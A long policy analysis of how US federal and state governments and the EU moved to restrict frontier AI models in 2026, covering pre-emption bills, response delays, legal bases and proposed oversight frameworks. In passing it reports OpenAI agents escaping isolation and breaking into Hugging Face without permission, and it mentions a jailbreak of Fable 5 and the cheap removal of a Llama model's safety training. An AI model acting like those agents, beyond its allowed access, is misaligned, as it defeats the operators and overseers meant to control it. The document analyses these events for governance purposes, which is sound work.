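Supporters of federal pre-emption have tried to block state AI laws through Congress, the courts and a federal agency. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law (Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). Congress does have that authority, so its bills matter more than the president's order or the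 agency's statement.

The June draft would have placed a three-year block on state laws aimed at how companies develop models. Trahan said it would have blocked California's rules on publishing training data and marking AI-generated content as well as the frontier safety laws (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act is narrower, covering only risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but it has no end date.

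The bill would bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but a state might argue that duties already in force are not new. The sponsors evidently meant to include those duties, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the bill's targets. States could still enforce general laws, probably including those behind California's lawsuit against OpenAI. State attorneys general could also receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

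Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, wants one standard for companies in all 50 states. CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast AI would spread. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, accepts federal rules for catastrophic risks that cross state lines but objects to broad pre-emption. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said in a debate covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

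On 19 November Trahan proposed a compromise called floor pre-emption, under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. This would protect the states' work but give companies less of the uniformity they want. It would also require deciding which law is stricter, which may not be obvious. For example, New York's 72-hour deadline is tighter than California's 15 days, but a law with a tighter deadline could still cover fewer kinds of incident.

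### The main objections

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that large companies want rules that protect them from competitors. The size thresholds in these bills are a good answer to the simplest version of that charge, because a start-up would escape most of the duties. The charge fits Anthropic's bill better in another respect, because the company lost its best models to a government order in June and by October was promoting a law under which only a judge could do that again. The thezvi newsletter concludes that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. Bullock offers a kinder explanation, that people who take safety seriously might still distrust this administration with the power to shut down models. Anthropic could have both motives, and the bill should be judged on its terms.

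A more practical danger is that developers could capture the auditors, whom they would choose and pay under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill. The FRONTIER Act bans payment tied to results in its annual audits, requires licensed auditors to show that they are independent of the industry, and orders a yearly government study of the audit market. But it also shields licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits if a model they approved causes a catastrophe, which removes one reason for them to be strict.

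Critics also worry about delay. None of the four bills in the table makes a developer wait for government approval before releasing a model, so routine launches should not slow down much. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be available at once, but the rest of the law would take longer. If Congress passed it in early 2027, developers would not have to publish their frameworks until early 2028, and the licensed assessments would probably start no earlier than mid-2028.

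The objection about China has already influenced policy. *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it was Trump's reason for shelving his own executive order in May. The objection is unconvincing against disclosure and audits, because they cost little compared with the $10 billion that puts a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top group. An emergency order could cost a company more, but only if officials misjudged the danger or the danger was real. The objection is much stronger against the Sanders-Casar ban and has some force against Amodei's waiting period. Both would slow American developers without binding Chinese ones, so their supporters need either an international agreement or a good reason to think the American lead is large enough.

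Others think the bills do too little. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group made this complaint about the June draft. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that under Anthropic's bill the government could not stop a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that helped with fraud. The FRONTIER Act has almost the same threshold, so the criticism applies there too. A high threshold protects developers from orders like the one in June. But in a large middle range of cases, such as a jailbreak that could help criminals steal $200 million from hospitals, no official could use the new power, and those who were worried enough would probably go back to making phone calls.

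### Where the bills stand

Congress has advanced the easier parts of Obernolte and Trahan's draft. After June, the two split it into 11 bills, most of them about research, education and the workforce. In the summer, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, Saxena reported, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill on the floor in December.

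The midterm elections changed those plans. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and the new Congress meets in January. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. The new version would include floor pre-emption and require more incident reporting, as well as disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan has published a summary but not the full text.

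Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic AI risks with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar (The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus in November to help write legislation. Anthropic is also revising its bill. The Next Web reported that the company told critics the clause overriding state laws was "not precise enough".

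A Democratic majority makes weak pre-emption bills less likely to pass, but it doesn't guarantee a strong safety law, because Trump can veto one and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override him on their own. States can pass laws without his approval. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers in the coming session, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January whatever Congress does.

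## How fast and how consistently governments acted

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, but federal officials had been intervening since April. The table compares five American cases with the EU's response to Mythos Preview.

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Hugging Face break-in | Weaknesses in cryptography | EU and Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
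| Shock | Announcement, 7 April | Release, 9 June, then Amazon's jailbreak report | No public shock; officials saw the model from late May | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | Companies' private reports, from the summer | Announcement, 7 April |
| First official act | Warning to bank chiefs, 7 April | Request to fix or withdraw the model, according to David Sacks | Request to limit the launch, June | Letter from House members, 31 July | Request to pause research, some weeks before December | Requests for access, spring |
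| First act binding a developer | None | Licence requirement, 12 June | None | Subpoenas, October | None known | Requests for information, 24 August |
| Published general rule | None | None | None | None; voluntary Accord, 29 September | None | AI Act, 2024 |
| Legal basis | None cited for the objection to wider access | Export-control law | None known | Consumer-protection and nuisance law | None known | AI Act |
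| Stated criteria | None | None | None | General standards in those laws | None | 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Route of appeal | None | Narrow claims in court | None | Courts | None | EU Court of Justice |
| How the restriction ended | Anthropic widened access in June and October | Commerce withdrew it, 30 June | General release, 9 July | No official restricted a model | Unresolved in early December | The Commission restricted nothing |

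### Measuring the delays

People who call governments slow may have different delays in mind. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about robots, proposes measuring reporting latency (how long information takes to arrive) separately from institutional response time. For frontier models, it helps to split the response into three intervals that all start at the shock:

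- response time, which ends with the first official act of any kind
- binding time, which ends with the first act that legally compels a developer to do something
- rule time, which ends when a government publishes a rule covering all comparable developers

The American response time for Mythos Preview was zero days, because the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair warned the banks on the day of the announcement. Four weeks later, the Commerce Department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a step that Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change of approach. Fifty-six days after the announcement, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, and the agencies' review framework is dated 59 days after that. But the order binds only federal agencies, and the White House never published the framework,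 so binding time and rule time were both still running on 5 December, after 242 days.

Commerce was much quicker with Fable 5. It issued its directive three days after the release, partly relaxed it two weeks later, and withdrew it after 18 days. The episode took three weeks and produced no general rule. With GPT-5.6, officials acted before the launch, and the restriction lasted 13 days.

OpenAI took longer to disclose its part in the Hugging Face break-in than officials then took to respond. Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and OpenAI announced its role 56 days later. The first known letter from Congress followed within ten days. The first subpoenas took at least ten weeks, and California sued after 118 days.

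In the EU, by contrast, the general rule came before the first binding action. The rule had applied to developers for eight months when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the EU's rule time was negative. Its binding time was 139 days because the AI Office could not send formal requests until its powers began in August. The office sent its first requests within about three weeks of gaining those powers.

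These delays varied widely relative to the time between major model releases. Anthropic and OpenAI made prominent launches on 7 April, 9 June, 26 June, 1 September and 3 September, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that both released more models on 22 September. These six dates span 168 days, with an average gap of about five weeks. The list leaves out smaller releases, so the true pace was faster. The Fable 5 order took a small fraction of the average gap, while the review framework took more than three times as long as the gap. Both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 came out before the agencies had finished the framework.

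### Are governments too slow?

The complaint that law trails behind fast-changing technology is usually called the pacing problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this mismatch, with models improving from month to month while major laws take years. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a structured survey of experts on European AI policy, most respondents expected AI to outpace governments' ability to regulate it over the next decade. One respondent objected that the claim is old and "not universally true".

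The events of 2026 support the complaint that governments are slow to make rules, but not that they are slow to intervene in single cases. The Commerce Department took a product away from every user three days after its release. If anything, it acted too fast for its own purposes, since it spent the following weeks working out with Anthropic what it wanted.

The United States lacks a published rule mostly because of decisions that officials could have made differently, not because drafting was slow. The agencies met their 60-day deadline, and The Next Web noted that the framework was unclassified, so the White House could have released it in August. A reporting rule had existed under Biden's order, but Trump revoked it more than a year before Mythos Preview. The American case fits well with the criticism in Technology Liberation Front's *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018)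 that worry about pacing partly rests on technological determinism, the belief that technology acts on society from outside while people can only chase it.

Legislatures can sometimes act quickly too. In early July, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute article. That was three months after Mythos Preview, although legislators may well have started work on the law before April. The EU is a better example of the pacing problem, even though its law came first. It gave developers and regulators more than two years between adopting the AI Act and enforcing the rules on frontier models, and the first restricted models arrived during that time.

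Acting slowly may also have benefits. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) uses finance theory to argue that waiting can be valuable and that changing the rules for every innovation risks getting governance wrong. AISI's tests partly support this. A rule written in April could have used the institute's first simulated company network to distinguish Mythos Preview from other models, but by late July several public models had passed that test and the rule would have needed rewriting. Thresholds based on training compute have a similar weakness, since developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing time to answer.

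Technical thresholds can go out of date when a better model appears, which is a reason to wait before setting them. That reason is much weaker for procedural rules such as a duty to give reasons or a right to a hearing, which do not go out of date in this way. Officials would have lost little by having both in place before June.

### Whether the fast acts were well founded

The warning to the banks on 7 April was justified, because outside tests confirmed the advance in hacking and, if the warning had been mistaken, the banks would only have held some unnecessary meetings and lost some staff time.

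The government gave less public justification for the Fable 5 order. Bailey complained in mid-July that it had still not officially said what triggered the order or why it ended. He added, consistent with Anthropic's own tests, that the weakness Amazon reportedly found was also present in less capable models, some on the market since October 2025.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision entirely arbitrary because it was based on neither a formal testing process nor agreed thresholds. This may be slightly too strong, since CAISI seems to have tested the model beforehand, but nobody outside the government can tell what CAISI found.

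The order also had a thin legal basis for a measure that took effect in ninety minutes. Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that companies had relied on three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, when they treated remote access to software as outside export controls. BIS still had all three on its website in June. But the law firm accepts that the public record gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

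The quick withdrawal may have been an admission that the order was a mistake, which fits Anthropic's tests of rival models. It could equally mean that Anthropic had fixed a real problem, which fits the company's new classifier.

Officials were in a better position with GPT-5.6 because they had been examining it for a month when they asked OpenAI to hold it back. They have not published what they found.

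In December, the NSA publicly warned about encryption sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei, but after months of private talks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. The private talks had apparently not produced an agreed public explanation.

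Officials can reasonably warn people first and check the details later, because a mistaken warning is easy to correct. Switching off a product for every customer would do much more harm if it were a mistake, so it needs stronger evidence, but the government published none in that case.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described one reason why it is hard to regulate a technology at the right time. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it, and controlling it is expensive or politically impossible.

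*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, tests this against several decades of experience and finds the tension real but not crippling. Societies have coped well with new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways. For example, the chemistry of pollution stayed the same as cars and factories changed. Societies have coped worse with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define.

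Security staff already know how intruders exploit software flaws and how to fix them, so British and Singaporean officials could give sensible advice within about a week of the Mythos Preview announcement. But Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from a general ability to write and reason about code, and American officials have had great trouble defining which models should be reviewed as a result.

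AISI measured Mythos Preview's abilities within days, so a lack of early information was not a serious obstacle in April for a government with good testers. Countries without such an institute knew much less, mostly because they lacked access and staff.

Controlling a hosted model after release was also easier than Collingridge's account would suggest. Fable 5 became unavailable within hours of the order, partly because it had been public for only three days. A model that hospitals had used for a year would be much harder to remove.

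Open-weight models are a better fit, because the power to recall them ends when the developer publishes the weights. But CAISI and AISI had results for Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, so their governments lacked that power because of jurisdiction as much as timing.

Cryptography is the clearest example of control that comes late. So much software uses the older encryption systems that US agencies have until the 2030s to finish replacing them. However, the difficulty is in removing the encryption, not the AI that found its weaknesses.

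The Hugging Face break-in fits neither half of the dilemma. One OpenAI team had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in May, but officials did not know about it because no rule required the company to tell them.

Collingridge's argument may apply better to the industry than to any one model. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments lasting years. Investors and suppliers who have bet that much on fast progress have good reason to resist a general slowdown. Governments could find a slowdown harder to impose each year, even if switching off a single hosted model stays easy.

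### Coherence, judged in pairs

In June, the government treated comparable models from Anthropic and OpenAI differently, giving Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request. The argument for the difference is that Fable 5 was already public when someone reported a way past its safeguards, while GPT-5.6 had not launched. By the end of the month, the results were much more alike than the order and the request had been. On 26 June, the two companies announced within hours of each other that they were releasing models to customers the government had approved, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

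The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day, argued that the two cases proved the June executive order had created an involuntary system of pre-approval. The essay is right about the effect on customers but overstates the order's role, since Commerce relied on export law against Anthropic and would have had the same power without the order.

It is hard to say whether treatment has become more even since then, because neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results of government reviews or say who took part. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review before its September release, and Sam Altman called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

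The Trump administration's AI framework deliberately treats closed and open-weight models differently. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. A voluntary American scheme indeed cannot reach Kimi's developer, Moonshot, but that doesn't explain why the framework leaves out open models from American companies, which could take part as easily as anyone else. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) suggested in August that officials were reconsidering, but there has been no public sign of a change. One odd result of the different treatment is that CAISI published test scores for Kimi K3, which Washington could not restrict, but not for GPT-5.6, which Washington did restrict.

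The contrast between chip exports and model access is harder to defend. When the administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered advanced chips and model weights, it promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* found it unclear what form this would take or when it would arrive. In June, Dean Ball found it baffling that allies lost access to models while the administration was willing to loosen chip controls for China. Selling chips while restricting a model could make sense if a government thought the model was the more immediate danger, but nobody in the administration has made that argument in public.

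The clearest contradictions have been between American agencies. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting its models too much, and Commerce then acted because the limits were too weak. The licence requirement also came ten days after an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. The order's wording allowed this, but a developer reading it on 2 June would have wrongly concluded that no licence requirement was coming.

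In July, CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AISI. In September, according to ITPro's summary of a Politico story, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI their new models until American authorities had tested them. A senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, it was another unpublished rule. Three weeks later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the review framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

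American agencies and rules have repeatedly conflicted with one another, so US policy is incoherent in at least that respect. The June cases appear to show unequal treatment, and the later ones are too secret to judge. The EU's consistency is still untested.

### What so few cases can show

All six cases occurred within eight months, and five involve the same American administration. They are also not independent, since OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The EU had held its enforcement powers for only four months by early December.

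The public cases may also be unrepresentative. VandeHei gives no names, dates or reasons for the models that the administration reportedly rejected or pulled back in private. The American record is better or worse than it looks here depending on whether those interventions were quick and consistent or arbitrary. Officials may also have examined other models and rightly left them alone, which would count in their favour but not appear in the public record.

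Some of the intervals depend heavily on which starting date is used. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before 7 April, so if officials knew about it during those weeks, their same-day response was slower than it seems. The three days for Fable 5 are counted from its release because nobody has published the date when Amazon told the government about the jailbreak. Commerce may have decided within hours of that conversation.

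## What a coherent framework would require

In each of the 2026 cases, officials had to answer similar questions, usually after a problem had already arisen. A standing framework would answer them in advance: which models it covers, who tests them, what evidence justifies action, who may restrict or stop a model, who keeps access in the meantime, how a company can challenge the decision, when access is restored, how developers report incidents, and what information allies receive.

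### What was missing when nobody stopped a system

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, studied how harmful AI systems come to a halt. Following fixed instructions, two language models from rival companies separately coded 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. After Perez removed cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 incidents remained, and nothing interrupted the system in about 80% of them.

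The 241 incidents that were stopped were most often stopped by a company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product (76 cases), followed by orders from officials (58) and courts (41). Built-in technical cut-offs stopped 32. Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 of them, somebody had the means to stop the incident but did not use them. In the other 632, something was missing, usually legal or institutional authority (506 cases) rather than technology (126). In incidents involving physical harm and in those involving agents, what was missing was mostly technical.

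These figures have several limits. The database records things that went wrong, so it rarely includes quiet, successful stops, and a product withdrawn after the harm was complete does not count as a stop. The two language models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 hard or high-stakes cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The finding about legal authority depends heavily on a coding rule that treats deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although nobody can reliably screen such content in advance.

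The study is only indirect evidence about restricted models, because most of the incidents involved problems such as misinformation and biased classification. Of the 30 agents that lacked a technical means, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents. Still, the results suggest that a working off switch is not enough if nobody has clear authority to use it.

Perez also surveyed forty instruments written to govern AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain binding stopping requirements: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU's covers general-purpose models themselves, through the Commission's power to restrict or recall them. None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. The survey does not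 cover every country, and it leaves out general laws such as the export rules that the Commerce Department used against Fable 5.

### Which models to cover and who tests them

A developer should be able to tell before training ends whether its model faces review. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, with the detailed tests kept classified. American export rules worked this way for decades. Officials published bit lengths for encryption and performance figures for computers but kept their assessment methods secret.

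It is difficult to find a screen that stays useful, because training compute is becoming a weaker guide to a model's ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines frontier AI as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This threshold rises automatically as models improve, but it would also cover many models that add no new danger, and general benchmarks measure hacking skill only indirectly.

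On testing, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation wants the Pentagon to designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. The centres' agreements with the government restrict other work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

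Adding an assessor would take time and money, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. The centres' independence is the main difficulty because they work under contract to the Pentagon, which spent much of 2026 fighting Anthropic in court. They would probably be good at catching technical errors but less able to counter political pressure.

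### When to restrict a model, and who decides

Governments could settle in advance what evidence would justify a restriction by starting from a safety case, which is a developer's argument, supported by tests, that its model is safe enough for the planned release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes safety cases as an emerging way to justify release decisions. Officials could then restrict a model only if they showed that a specific claim in the safety case was false and that the resulting danger exceeded what available models already pose. If Anthropic's test results are right, Amazon's jailbreak would not have met that standard.

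Most of the evidence would still come from the developer, which wants to release the model. Comparing a model with its rivals also stops working if every model on the market is too dangerous.

Perez proposes giving the agency that oversees a system emergency power to order companies to interrupt specified activity when serious harm is imminent. The agency would give reasons for each order and limit disruption to other users. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Executive Order 14409 instead divides security tasks among several officials without naming a lead.

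An agent is hard to stop because it can run in several places at once. If a developer stops its model from answering, the agent's program can keep running on a customer's server, and other services may still carry out instructions the agent has already sent. The June order needed only Anthropic's cooperation because the company hosted the models. Stopping a runaway agent could take several companies, perhaps in different countries, so Perez wants them to agree on a plan before anyone deploys the system.

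### Access, appeals and the way back

While a model is restricted, someone has to decide who may still use it. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for selecting trusted partners by their function. Such criteria could admit a volunteer who maintains software that hospitals rely on, even if that person has never bought anything from an AI company.

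Published criteria would also make the political favouritism that Londoño warned about easier to spot. But open criteria could let in far more organisations than the 200 or so that had Mythos Preview in June, and every new account gives intruders another way in.

De Mooy recommends written reasons that cover the evidence and the standard applied, with narrow redactions for security, and an appeal to a different government authority. The AI Kill Switch Act contains a workable timetable. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get a decision within five days, while the order stayed in force. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, so a review on that schedule would have finished well before they ended.

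However, winning an appeal may not end a restriction for long. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts how a court blocked the ban because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then withdrew the ban and issued a second one with the same effect. An appeal body for AI would need to rule on the reasons for a restriction, so that officials could not reimpose it just by sending another letter.

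Governments could borrow a procedure for restoring access from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two fatal crashes and before anyone had formally established their cause. It set no date for the aircraft's return. In November 2020 it lifted the ban and listed the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. An order restricting an AI model could likewise name the fault, the test that would show the developer had fixed it, and the person who certifies the result.

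Repairs to a model are harder to verify than repairs to an aircraft. Anthropic could show that its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique, but not that it would block the next one. If officials demanded proof that no serious jailbreak existed, the model would never become available again, so the test has to be whether the known fault is fixed.

### Reporting incidents and telling allies

California and New York require developers to report some serious incidents, but Perez notes that neither law specifies what the receiving office should do with a report or ensures that the office has the expertise to intervene. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a government clearinghouse that would pass each report to a standing group of defenders for that kind of threat, such as hacking or model theft. Each group would agree in advance on the immediate steps it would take. The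 scheme covers systems that companies use internally, so it would have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Companies have a reason to report as little as possible, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. Whistleblowers are a second source of information, and California and Connecticut now protect safety staff at frontier developers when they report a specific and substantial danger.

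Mehta's plan for cooperation between countries is modelled on banking supervision. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets standards that each country applies through its own regulator. National AI institutes could similarly share a format for reports and recognise each other's work. An agreement between them could also require a government to tell partner institutes about a restriction at the same time as it tells the developer. More countries will soon have an institute that could take part. On 8 June, four days before the order against Anthropic, Germany decided to found one, according to the Institute for Law & AI's website (LawAI, 2026).

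The United States has the least to gain from such an agreement because it already has the models and reportedly wants to test them before its allies do. Allies would need to offer something in return, such as AISI's testing expertise.

### A proposal from bank supervision

Mehta's larger argument is that reviewers examine one model at a time and miss risks that build up across the industry. A jailbreak that works on one company's agents, for example, may also work on similar agents elsewhere. Bank supervisors faced a comparable problem in 2008, and afterwards made banks hold more capital against risk. Mehta would have AI companies do more safety work, such as testing, isolation and outside audits, depending on three measures of each internal system:

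- Effective compute-at-risk multiplies the computing power used in training by two scores between 0 and 1, for the system's autonomy and its reach into other systems.
- Cumulative red-team hours count expert testing, with a discount for testers who lack independence or access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 100 hours from a fully independent tester who can only send the model prompts count as 20.
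- The alignment robustness score measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers put it under pressure.

Companies whose failure would damage the whole sector would face stricter requirements, and the requirements would tighten for everyone when capabilities rose unusually fast.

The proposal addresses a real gap, since the review under Executive Order 14409 starts only shortly before release. But the Hugging Face break-in shows a weakness in the first measure. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, so it would probably have given them a very low score for reach until they got out. Mehta sets a minimum score for highly capable models because isolation can fail, though any particular minimum would be a guess. The comparison with banks is also limited, because capital absorbs losses when a bank misjudges a risk, while hours of past testing don't absorb the damage from an escaped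 model.

### Would reviews create a backlog?

Officials may not be able to keep up if they review each new model separately. Nuclear licensing shows how slow such a process can become. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) cites the reactor company NuScale, whose review cost $500 million and involved 4,000 requests for further information. The paper attributes this to formal exchanges between the company and the regulator rather than inefficiency within either. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an 18-month limit on reviews of new reactors. Even that limit is about fifteen times the average gap between major launches by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

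Supporters of the executive order reply that it avoids this with a high threshold and a short deadline. David Sacks wrote that the review would apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to "incremental version numbers", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He added that the 30 calendar days could overlap with companies' other preparations without delaying a launch. De Mooy would also let the developer release the model when the deadline passes, unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it.

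The launches of September 2026 allow a rough test of the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI each released models twice between 1 and 22 September. If each release had needed 30 days of review, officials would have been examining at least four models at once in late August, not counting any from Google, Meta or xAI. That number is manageable, since CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May with a small staff. But thorough tests are scarcer, and Britain's AISI needed five months to prepare its hardest simulated network.

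A deadline limits how long developers wait, but it doesn't add testers. If reviewers run out of time, they have to allow a model's release before they finish testing it or find another legal reason to hold it.

A narrow threshold reduces the work of review, but version numbers are a poor way to decide which models meet it. The White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, even though the name sounds like a small step from GPT-5.5. It would be better to run a short automated test on every new model from a leading developer, then fully review only those that do much better than models already on sale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar screen for research plans, and notes that existing reviews by ethics boards and the US Food and Drug Administration are much slower than automation would allow.

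With a default to release, a backlog is more likely to make reviews superficial than to cause long delays. Preventing that would require more staff and better tests. *Who Can Say No?* suggests that AI companies publish how long they take to build and to check each system. If government reviewers also published their checking times, outsiders could judge whether 30 days was enough.

### Four views of who should be in charge

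People who favour voluntary cooperation argue that developers know their models best, and that government learns more by working with them than by giving them orders. They also fear losing ground to China. Sacks welcomed the shorter review because "every day counts" in the AI race. They also argue that an informal arrangement can change as quickly as the technology, while a statute would lock today's assumptions into law.

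Supporters of statutory testing want a government authority that can block a release. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. The group says each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. It wants mandatory standards, tests before release, and a fair, defined procedure for restricting a model. Government would do the independent checking at first, because a market of private assessors does not yet exist. Anthropic accepts the principle that government should be able to block a release. In June it asked for a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in Perez).

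The case for control by national-security agencies starts with the threat from foreign spies and hackers. The NSA understands offensive hacking and can test models in secret and keep the results from adversaries. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June the president directed these agencies to protect frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, and to work more closely with AI companies. Supporters of this view think published thresholds and partner lists would help attackers.

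Others would divide authority among several independent bodies that check one another, because they do not fully trust any single one. *Who Can Say No?* observes that companies build and decide, outside evaluators can warn but not stop anything, and governments have power only within their borders. It calls for a supervisor outside the company with authority to stop a system, and a named person inside who answers for each major decision. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) would also give power to the organisations that use AI. It accepts strong controls on the release of dangerous models, but argues that a bank or hospital should decide what an AI agent may do in its own operations, because it bears the consequences.

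Some proposals combine these views. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the main state rules as federal law, override the states, and strengthen CAISI and make it the government's leading evaluator.

### Where they disagree

Voluntary cooperation requires the most trust in developers. OpenAI and Anthropic earned some of that trust by disclosing break-ins that no law clearly required them to report. But OpenAI had also restarted its tests after security staff responded to a warning sign, which suggests that a company that reports accidents honestly may still be too slow to stop them.

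Control by security agencies requires the most trust in the president and his officials, since outsiders would see little of what they did. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the secret review with drug approval and vehicle safety, where published criteria and records allow courts, journalists and independent experts to check officials' decisions. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that even the administration did not seem to know its own requirements for a broad release. A statute would also rely on officials, but it would require them to give reasons and defend them on appeal.

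People also disagree about how good the tests are. An official veto makes more sense if tests can reliably identify dangerous models. AISI's tests have been good at tracking progress in hacking, but a setup error made its hardest network easier than intended. Several testers using different methods would be more likely to catch such errors, though they could all make the same mistake if they depended on the same developer's data.

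The events of 2026 give reasons to distrust both companies and officials when they act alone, which favours a statute with a narrow blocking power and more than one tester. This would be slower than a phone call from the White House, but an emergency order that expires quickly would recover much of the speed.

### What no framework can recall

Open-weight models limit all four approaches, because nobody can recall published weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* adds that a test of the original model shows little about modified versions. It cites an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 on computing to remove the safety training from a large Llama model. A useful test before publication would therefore have to include attempts to retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

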